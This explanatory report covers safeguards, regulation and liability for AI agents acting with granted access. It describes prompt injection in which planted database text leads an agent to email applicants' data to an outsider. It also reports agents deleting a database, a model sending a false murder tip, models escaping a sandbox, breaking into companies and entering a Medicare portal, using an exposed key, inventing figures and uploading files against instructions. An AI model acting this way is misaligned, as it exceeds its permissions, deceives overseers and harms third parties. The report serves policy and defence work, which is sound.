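CaMeL's protection can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In one test, an agent summarised a database of job applicants and told a second agent to send the summary to a colleague. Text planted in the database reached the second agent as part of its instructions, and that agent emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues stopped these attacks by sending instructions and data through separate channels, but this reduced GPT-5.5's success rate further, to 66.0%. An owner who splits the bookkeeping between two agents to satisfy the Rule of Two could run into the same problem.

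Other designs have a similar trade-off. *SPA* (2026), a system for agents that remember earlier requests, completed 53% of its test tasks without the separation and 29% with it, while the share of successful attacks fell only from 0.4% to zero. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) finds that arranging a group of agents better recovers some of the lost usefulness, but only up to a limit.

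Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that these comparisons overlook the benefit of giving the owner less to approve. Their agent asks for approval only when untrusted text could have influenced an important action. Running on OpenAI's o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without asking anyone, compared with 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every important action. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole email, so an email listing ten jobs needs one approval instead of ten. This makes that one approval much more important, because a user who vouches for a forged invoice removes the protection.

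Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address invented facts or misread instructions. The agent could still pay the wrong Harlow or delete the disputed supplier's records, even if no stranger is involved.

### Spending caps and signed payments

A spending cap is simpler. The bank or card company refuses any payment above the limit, and the agent can't change the limit unless someone has given it access to the account's settings. The cap works the same way whether the agent made a mistake or a stranger tricked it.

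Signed payment authorisations can be more specific than a spending cap. Since April 2026, Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) has let agents buy things while the user is away. The user first signs an "open mandate", which can set a budget and the cards or accounts the agent may use, according to AP2's documentation. The agent then chooses the goods, the shop signs the final order, and the agent signs a second mandate for that exact order and amount. The companies handling the payment check that the second mandate is within the limits of the first and has not been used before. AP2's specification also describes how the signed records can serve as evidence in a dispute.

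The signatures protect the order once someone has signed it, but not the process of choosing it. A dishonest product listing could lead the agent to buy the wrong thing within its budget, and every signature would still be valid. Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight of them as high. They could find no complete public system, so they built their own to demonstrate attacks.

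The card industry's standards for AI agents are also at an early stage. Visa, Mastercard and Ant International have begun work on common standards for recognising agents that shop for people, according to The Straits Times' *Visa, Mastercard and Ant International team up on AI agent trust framework* (2026). PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, is developing a way for the companies involved in a payment to see what the customer authorised.

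A signed limit is only useful if somebody enforces it. A card issuer can check the shop, the amount and the expiry date before any money moves. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) examines payments in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to keep a steady value, where only the program that runs the currency checks the payment. It checks what the payer's wallet signed, which may leave out some of what the user agreed to. Of the 26,653 payments sampled, 98.7% used a form that anyone holding the signature could submit. That person could not change the recipient or the amount, but in the usual form the signature doesn't identify the order, so a shop might accept the payment for a different order at the same price.

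### What a cap of $5,000 a day limits

Suppose an agent can pay out at most $5,000 a day, and its owner takes two days to notice a problem and cancel its access. The most it can lose in direct payments is:

**$5,000 a day × 2 days = $10,000**

The main advantage of a cap is that nobody has to estimate how often the agent makes mistakes. But the calculation holds only if the cap covers every way of paying, including cards, transfers and refunds, and applies to any 24-hour period. If it resets at midnight, an agent that goes wrong late on Monday can spend $5,000 on each of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday before the 48 hours are up, or $15,000 in all. The owner also has to cancel any payments the agent has scheduled for later.

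A cap of this size would have stopped the building-materials firm's £18,000 payment to the wrong Harlow. It would also block a payment of that size to the correct one, so the owner would have to approve every large invoice personally. A company that pays out millions a day would need a cap too high to protect it much. If a shared fault hit 1,000 firms with the same cap and the same two-day delay, their combined losses could reach $10 million.

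A cap on payments would not prevent some of the worst things the agent could do, because they involve no payment. It could email the payroll file to a stranger. It could tell a customer that a beam will carry more than it can, and the customer might build with it. It could order £60,000 of timber on 30 days' credit, and the firm would still owe the money after the owner had switched the agent off. A cap would also not have stopped the agent that invoiced strangers for $12,350, because it was asking for money, not spending it.

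The owner could also cap the number of emails an agent sends or orders it places. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* notes that narrow permissions restrict what an agent can do but not necessarily how often. A limit of 20 emails a day would prevent a mass mailing, but the agent could still leak the payroll file in a single email.

### Backups, delays and undo

A single request deleted both PocketOS's live database and its backups, so the first requirement for a backup is that the agent's credentials can't delete it. If the firm makes a copy every night and the agent wipes the supplier records, the firm loses at most a day's work, provided someone notices promptly.

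Backups help much less with slow errors. If the firm keeps 14 nightly copies and discovers after three weeks that the agent has been mixing up two suppliers' accounts, every copy contains the mistake. Restoring an old copy would also remove the correct changes made since. A business therefore needs a reliable record that separates legitimate changes from harmful ones, as Yogesh Badwe of Druva, which sells backups, told TechTarget.

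A delay can make a payment reversible. Suppose the bank holds every payment to a new account for three days, and the owner still takes two days to spot a problem. The owner can then cancel the payment to the stranger before any money leaves, and the loss falls from a possible $10,000 to nothing. This works only if someone checks the payments and notices the problem before the delay ends. The delay also means the firm will wait longer for timber from a new supplier who wants payment before delivery.

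The usual method for deletions is a bin that keeps deleted items for about a month. This requires little beyond extra storage, and it can let the agent work more freely. Badwe argues that asking a person to approve an easily reversed action defeats much of the purpose of automation.

Parkinson and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal called the Irreversibility Budget, which counts the loss that would remain after any attempt to undo an agent's action and limits the total over a period. This would extend the spending cap to things other than money. But someone would first have to decide how much loss to count for a leaked payroll file, which no later repair can make secret again once a stranger has read it.

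It also matters who undoes the damage. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer quoted by TechTarget, describes an agent that tries to repair a failing service by restarting it, adding capacity, redirecting traffic and restoring an older version. Each step might be reasonable, but together they could make things worse, much as Knight Capital's staff did when they removed the new code from the seven working servers.

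### Identities, logs and revocation

The firm's agent should have its own login at the bank instead of using the owner's. The bank's records would then show which payments the agent made, and the owner could cancel the agent's access without losing their own.

Alan Chan, who led the 2023 paper on increasingly agentic systems, has worked with colleagues on applying this more widely in two later papers. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that show others they are dealing with an agent, along with real-time monitoring and activity logs. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds shared systems for reversing an agent's harmful actions and for tracing its actions to a person or company, so that a supplier who received a strange order could find out whose agent sent it.

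Knowing which agent is acting doesn't establish that it is still reliable. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) observes that most designs base an agent's authority on its permissions, its task or its user's intent, without checking whether the evidence of its safety still applies. For example, if the developer replaces the underlying model, the bookkeeping agent keeps its access to the bank even though the owner has experience only with the old model.

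Logs block nothing by themselves, but they can help the owner notice a problem sooner than the two days assumed in the calculation. If the owner noticed within an hour, the maximum loss would fall from $10,000 only to $5,000, because the agent could spend a whole day's allowance in a minute. To lower it more through fast detection, the owner would also need an hourly cap.

Ordinary access logs record which account did something and when. They may not show what prompted an agent to do it, so a useful log also has to include the instruction and the text the agent had read. This makes the log sensitive. Goel warns that logs can expose passwords and keys, for instance when a failed command prints one in an error message. The agent also must not be able to edit the log, because it could delete the evidence while following an instruction to tidy up.

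Revocation means cancelling an agent's credentials. The owner needs to know in advance who can do it and how long it takes. Short-lived credentials help because they expire even if nobody acts. Cancelling a credential doesn't recall what the agent has already sent. In the stablecoin payments that You and colleagues studied, a cancellation counts only if the network records it before the payment. If the bookkeeping agent stops halfway through a batch of 40 payments, someone has to use the log to work out which suppliers have not been paid.

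An owner who wants false accounts can switch off the firm's own log and leave the agent's credentials in place. The owner would find it harder to remove the bank's payment records or the email provider's copies of what the agent sent.

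## Rules on approval, incident reporting and liability

The owner of the building-materials firm can cap the agent's payments and log its actions, but few laws would require the owner to do either. Binding rules on AI apply mainly to sensitive uses, such as hiring, and to the developers of the largest models. The guidance for ordinary business agents is mostly voluntary. When an agent causes a loss, courts usually have to apply law that is much older than AI.

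### Approval

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems, or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

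Neither article requires a person to approve every action. Oversight has to suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, so it might be enough for someone to watch the agent with a stop button at hand. The Act also sets no minimum for how many mistakes an overseer must catch, so a company might comply even if its overseers missed most of them, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

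These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, which suits general-purpose agents badly. Its list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants, dismissing workers, scoring people's credit and deciding on benefits, but not bookkeeping, paying suppliers or maintaining software, however much money or data an agent can access. Luna's hiring would probably count as high-risk in the EU, but its control of the shop's money would not.

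An agent's purpose can also change quickly, with no change to its permissions. Suppose the owner of the building-materials firm asks the bookkeeping agent to rank 40 job applications. The use is now high-risk, even if the developer never intended the agent for hiring. Under Article 25, a business that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the developer's duties, including risk management and technical documentation. A family firm could hardly document a model it can't inspect. Still, classifying by use has the advantage of concentrating the rules on decisions that can deprive someone of a job or a home, without burdening thousands of harmless uses.

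Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. It can help someone whose loan application an agent rejects, but not a company whose agent deletes its records.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which the government launched in January 2026, deals with agents more directly. It advises organisations to limit what an agent can access, to decide when a person must approve its actions, such as before irreversible ones, and to check over time whether that approval still works. This advice fits the evidence on approval fatigue much better than a general call for oversight does. The framework is voluntary, but organisations in Singapore remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

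The US standards institute NIST has no power to impose such rules on private companies. It started an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, but much of its work on agents consists of drafts and requests for comment. In a draft on agent identity, for example, Booth and colleagues ask for views on how to link an agent's identity to a person's, so that a system can identify who approved an action. NIST's advice can gain legal force indirectly if buyers write it into contracts, or if a court uses it to decide what a careful company would have done.

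Developers give similar advice to their customers. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. The document warns that the monitoring can miss problems and tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions. A customer who ignores this advice may find it harder to blame OpenAI if the agent causes harm.

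### What companies must report

Rules on reporting apply mostly to developers. The table shows the main ones, along with OpenAI's own policy.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
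| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers that signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for other serious harm | Safety chapter in effect since August 2025 |
| OpenAI's disclosure framework | OpenAI | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases | Voluntary, announced in September 2026 |

SB 53 requires reports of "critical safety incidents", of which there are four kinds:

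- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

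A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human supervision.

An agent could meet this definition without escaping. If it used valid logins to steal more than $1 billion with nobody supervising it, the developer would have to report the theft. An honest mistake that caused the same loss might not count. For example, an agent could cause losses that large by releasing an update as damaging as CrowdStrike's, but a faulty release is neither a cyberattack nor a theft. SB 53 therefore covers harm an agent does within its permissions only if the harm is enormous and resembles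 a crime. The deletion of PocketOS's database and the false police tip fall far below the threshold.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 had a broader definition. It could have covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 brought the definition close to California's. A high threshold helps a state office find serious incidents, which would be hard if it received a report of every mistaken payment. But officials then won't learn about small failures that might reveal a shared fault.

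The EU code's 15-day reporting deadline covers serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A large enough loss could therefore count even if the agent kept within its permissions. The reports go to the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and the public may never see them. The Next Web points out that the German wiki episode was neither a serious breach nor serious harm.

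OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting critical safety incidents to outsiders. The framework's four categories of risk are cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An agent that uses a valid login and mistakenly deletes a customer's records doesn't clearly belong in any of them.

None of these rules requires the building-materials firm to report anything, but data protection law sometimes does. If the agent emails the payroll file to a stranger, a British firm normally has to tell the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The duty also covers accidental loss of personal data, even if nobody broke in. No comparable duty applies if the agent pays £18,000 to the wrong supplier, so people outside the firm might never learn that it happened.

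### How long people waited to be told

Anthropic's model sent the false murder tip on 18 July 2026, and the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates that notice to 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before Anthropic published its account.

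The Australian government waited about as long to be told of an incident. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted portal for Medicare statistics on 18 June, but OpenAI did not tell Services Australia, the agency responsible, until 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). Emails and texts described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) show that there were also delays in Canberra.

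| Affected organisation | Date of the incident | Date it was told | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | 18 June | 10 September | 84 days |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | 7 October | 81 days |
| First company Claude broke into during tests | April | Late July or later | About 12 weeks or more |
| Hugging Face | July | July | About a week |

The last two rows draw on a comparison by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took about a week after the models' escape to realise that its own test was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI says it disclosed the incident publicly the day after it realised this, in a statement that Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full. The delay was shortest in the case where the victim had noticed an intruder.

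The legal deadlines might not have shortened these delays, even if the incidents had been serious enough to report. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. A developer that checks its logs once a quarter could take three months to discover one, report it two weeks later and still be on time. Requiring developers to search their logs regularly would help victims more than shortening the deadline.

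Such incidents are hard for victims to discover. Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both companies' cases, the party that caused the incident also held the main record of it, and checked that record only after something else prompted a search. Discovery is even harder when an agent acts within its permissions. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but the Philadelphia police had received an ordinary form. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to ask for contracts that require suppliers to tell them about incidents that start in the supplier's systems and reach theirs. The police could not have used that advice, because they had no contract with Anthropic.

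Legislators have concentrated on break-ins. Rep. Casar's office (2026) published a letter of 10 August in which 22 members of Congress asked Anthropic when it had learned of its models' attacks, when it first contacted the companies, and what rules governed such notices. They also asked how often in the past year its models had left a sandbox, used credentials nobody had issued to them, evaded monitoring or changed their own permissions. Anthropic could have answered that question completely without mentioning the police tip, because the model that sent it did none of those things.

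Public accounts also omit details for legitimate reasons. Anthropic notified the US government agencies involved in its October cases and briefed the White House, but did not publish the names of the affected organisations. It says some had asked not to be named, and that naming them could expose flaws in their systems. Withholding the names protects the victims, but it means outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account with them.

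### What an incident report should contain

Reporting an incident quickly is of limited use if nobody can tell from the report why the agent failed. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) look for a chain of causes, an approach they borrow from air accident investigation. Some causes come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or standing instructions, and others from the situation, such as a vague request, a planted email or a tool with too many permissions. The last cause is the agent's own error in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting.

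If the bookkeeping agent pays Harlow Tiles by mistake, for example, it may have overlooked the full name on the invoice, or it may have read the name correctly and picked the wrong entry from the supplier list. A clearer invoice might prevent the first error but not the second, and nobody could tell which had happened from a report that said only "paid wrong supplier".

Ezell and colleagues want three kinds of information, some of it in the report itself and the rest kept for investigators who ask.

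| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Relevant parts, with sensitive details removed | Everything that went into and came out of the model and the software around it, with times and identifiers |
| System | Exact version, public documentation and settings | Training methods, a history of changes and, in severe cases, access to the model itself |
| Tools | What each tool can do and reach, and whether it needs a login | What the agent did with it, what came back and how the agent got access |

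The last item matters most for harm through granted access. An investigator needs to know whether the user or the developer supplied the credential, or whether the agent created its own account. Otherwise, the investigator can't tell whether someone granted access deliberately or left an access token in a file.

Public databases rarely contain such details, because they rely on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant. Researchers showed that a malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the flaw. The public notices don't include enough detail to tell whether Copilot mistook the planted text for its user's request or recognised it as malicious and obeyed it anyway, so outsiders can't judge whether the fix dealt with the cause.

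Full logs contain people's private messages, which is a good reason not to keep them forever. When the paper appeared, Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if they broke its usage rules. Some approved customers could arrange for Anthropic to keep nothing. A customer who learned of an incident after 81 days, as the Philadelphia police did, might find the log no longer existed. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents handle money or can access people's accounts.

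They also acknowledge that nobody has built a secure system for sharing such reports, that regulators may lack the expertise to read them, and that companies worry a frank report will be used against them in court. Deciding what the reports are for could reduce some of these difficulties. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, treat the policy goal as one of seven choices in designing a reporting system. They also count events that could have caused harm as incidents, so a false tip that ended up as spam would qualify.

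### OpenAI's disclosure framework

After the wiki episode became public, OpenAI said it was "past time" to define standards for disclosing such incidents. It published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, with reports of six incidents.

Any OpenAI employee can flag a suspected case for the safety and alignment teams to review, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). OpenAI then puts the case on one of three tracks. It takes up to six business days to publish a case that is ready and up to 12 to publish one that needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can take it to senior leadership.

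The framework covers behaviour that the state laws would miss. In one of the six cases, a model found an exposed access key in public code and used it while looking for companies' earnings figures, then invented the figures when it could not find them. In another, agents uploaded a workbook to a public file-sharing service despite instructions to use only local files. Neither caused a catastrophe, but both are useful warnings for a firm that gives an agent a browser and confidential files.

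Its main weakness is that the slow track, which has no fixed deadline, generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, where someone outside OpenAI may need to act. Security and legal obligations can also delay publication. Some of the uploads that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 dated from October 2025. Judging whether the new deadlines work will take more than one set of reports. OpenAI itself also decides what counts as misalignment, and nobody can fine it for missing its deadlines.

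OpenAI is disclosing more than any law requires. *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the company's argument that decisions about AI should rest on evidence that people outside AI companies can examine. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company hopes its practice will inform shared standards and regulations.

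### Who pays when an agent errs

If the bookkeeping agent pays £18,000 to Harlow Tiles by mistake, the firm can usually demand the money back from Harlow Tiles. If a fraudster received the money and disappeared, the firm might try to recover its loss from the agent's developer, but software suppliers' contracts commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the firm pays £100 a month for the agent, it might recover no more than £1,200.

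A customer who relies on what a company's agent says is in a stronger position. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

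Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot and lost, but the case is a limited precedent. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, so a company with better safeguards might have won. The case also involved a chatbot that only gave advice, whereas an agent might have issued the refund itself.

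Nearly every US state has adopted a uniform law under which software can make a binding contract even if no person reviewed its terms. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they were careful or that someone else was to blame.

Compensation is harder to get for people who had no contract with the developer of the agent or of its model, such as those who received invoices for work they had not ordered. They could sue for negligence, but British and American courts are often reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses between strangers. Moffatt's claim avoided this problem because he was the airline's customer and had relied on information it gave him. The courts' reluctance leaves one of the largest gaps in the law, because most of the harm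 agents have done so far involves money or data, and hardly any involves physical injury.

New European rules only partly settle who is liable. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software even if they were not careless. But only individuals can claim, and the directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, so the building-materials firm could not use it to recover £18,000 or its customer records. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

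In the United States, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is only a discussion draft, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. As described, it could help the strangers who received the invoices. It would do less for the firm whose agent emptied its account, because the firm is the agent's user, not a third party. It also might not cover false accounts that the agent wrote on the owner's orders, because the owner intended them.

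### Whose permission counts

Users can give an agent their login to a website without having the right to authorize its access. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an agent that shops on Amazon through its users' accounts. Amazon said Perplexity had disguised the agent as an ordinary browser and ignored demands to stop. Perplexity argued that the agent acted for customers who were entitled to use their own accounts.

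In March 2026 a federal judge in California found that Amazon was likely to win and ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' accounts. In the judge's view, the users' permission was not enough without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month while Perplexity appealed. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), had established that a company could break US computer-crime law by entering users' accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even if the users had consented.

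If Amazon's view prevails, some of the access people grant to agents will be unlawful even when the agent does exactly what its user wants. The building-materials firm would have to check whether each supplier's website allows agents before letting its own agent log in. The best argument for this rule is that website operators bear some of the risk, including mistaken orders, disputed payments and agents hijacked by planted instructions, so they should have a say in whether to allow agents.

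Perplexity's side also has a good argument, because Amazon sells advertising and offers its own shopping assistants, so a right to refuse agents would let it exclude a competitor that might send customers elsewhere. A compromise would require agents to identify themselves and let websites refuse those that cause trouble, but not those that merely compete. Someone would then have to decide whether a website had refused an agent for causing trouble or for competing.

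### Negligence, strict liability and insurance

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm caused by its AI agent only if it failed to take reasonable care. This gives it a reason to add precautions that cost less than the losses they prevent, such as a backup the agent can't delete. The rule also protects a company that took sensible precautions but was unlucky. Judges know the rule well and can raise the standard as better safeguards become common, without waiting for a new law.

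Under a negligence rule, the victim has to prove that the company was careless, often with logs that only the company has. The rule also does little to limit how many agents a company runs. Suppose a company earns £50 a year from each customer's agent, and each agent causes strangers an average of £80 a year in losses even with every reasonable precaution. Because the company has been careful, it owes nothing, and it gains by signing up as many customers as it can. The economist Steven Shavell made this argument in general form in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980).

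Strict liability would make the company pay the £80 whether or not it was careless. The company would then lose £30 on each customer unless it raised its price, made the agent safer or stopped offering it. The victim would still have to show that the agent caused the loss, but not that anyone could have prevented it. This rule works well for harm caused by agents, because even developers often can't explain why their agents acted as they did.

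It is less clear who should be strictly liable. A developer doesn't know when a deployer has left its payroll folder open or set no limit on payments. If the developer always paid, the deployer would have less reason to fix these problems. If the deployer always paid, the developer would have less reason to correct a fault that affects thousands of customers. One solution is to let someone harmed by the agent claim from the deployer, which chose to use the agent and is easier to find, and to let the deployer recover a share from the developer if the model was at fault. This would work only if contracts could not cancel that right.

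Neither rule helps if the company can't pay. A firm with £200,000 in assets has little reason to fear a £10 million claim more than a £200,000 one, since either would ruin it. Compulsory insurance, like that for drivers, would make money available for victims. Insurers could also charge less to firms that cap the payments their AI agents can make and keep separate backups, so careful firms would benefit before anything went wrong.

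Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else bears part of the loss. Insurers are already pulling back from AI, and a fault shared by all their customers could bankrupt them. Since 1957, US law has partly addressed losses on that scale in the nuclear industry. Reactor operators must buy private insurance, and they all contribute to a common fund if the damage from one accident exceeds that cover, but the law caps their total liability. A similar fund for AI developers could cover losses from a shared fault up to some limit, and victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

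### The cost to careful and small companies

Rules like these can burden the companies that least need them. A developer that searches millions of transcripts will find incidents, have to report them and perhaps face lawsuits, and it will appear less safe than a developer that finds few because it never looks. METR's catalogue has the same problem, since Claude's many entries largely reflect how much Anthropic publishes.

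US aviation reduces this penalty. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid punishment by the aviation regulator. A similar system for AI could protect companies from fines over incidents they found and reported promptly, and punish companies that failed to look for incidents. Victims could still keep their right to compensation.

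Fixed compliance costs also weigh more heavily on small companies. If compliance costs £50,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a company with sales of £500,000 but 0.01% for one with sales of £500 million. Large companies may therefore support strict rules partly because their smaller rivals can't afford to comply. Strict liability could also put smaller developers at a disadvantage if only the largest could buy insurance.

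California and New York reduce this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a small company can run an agent with access to thousands of customers' accounts, and the company's revenue is a poor guide to how much damage the agent could do. Duties could instead depend on what an agent can access. The building-materials firm might only have to keep a log, while a company whose agents can make payments from 10,000 customers' accounts would need insurance, regular log reviews and a way to notify everyone affected. Small firms would still face some costs, but they could lower them by giving their agents less access.
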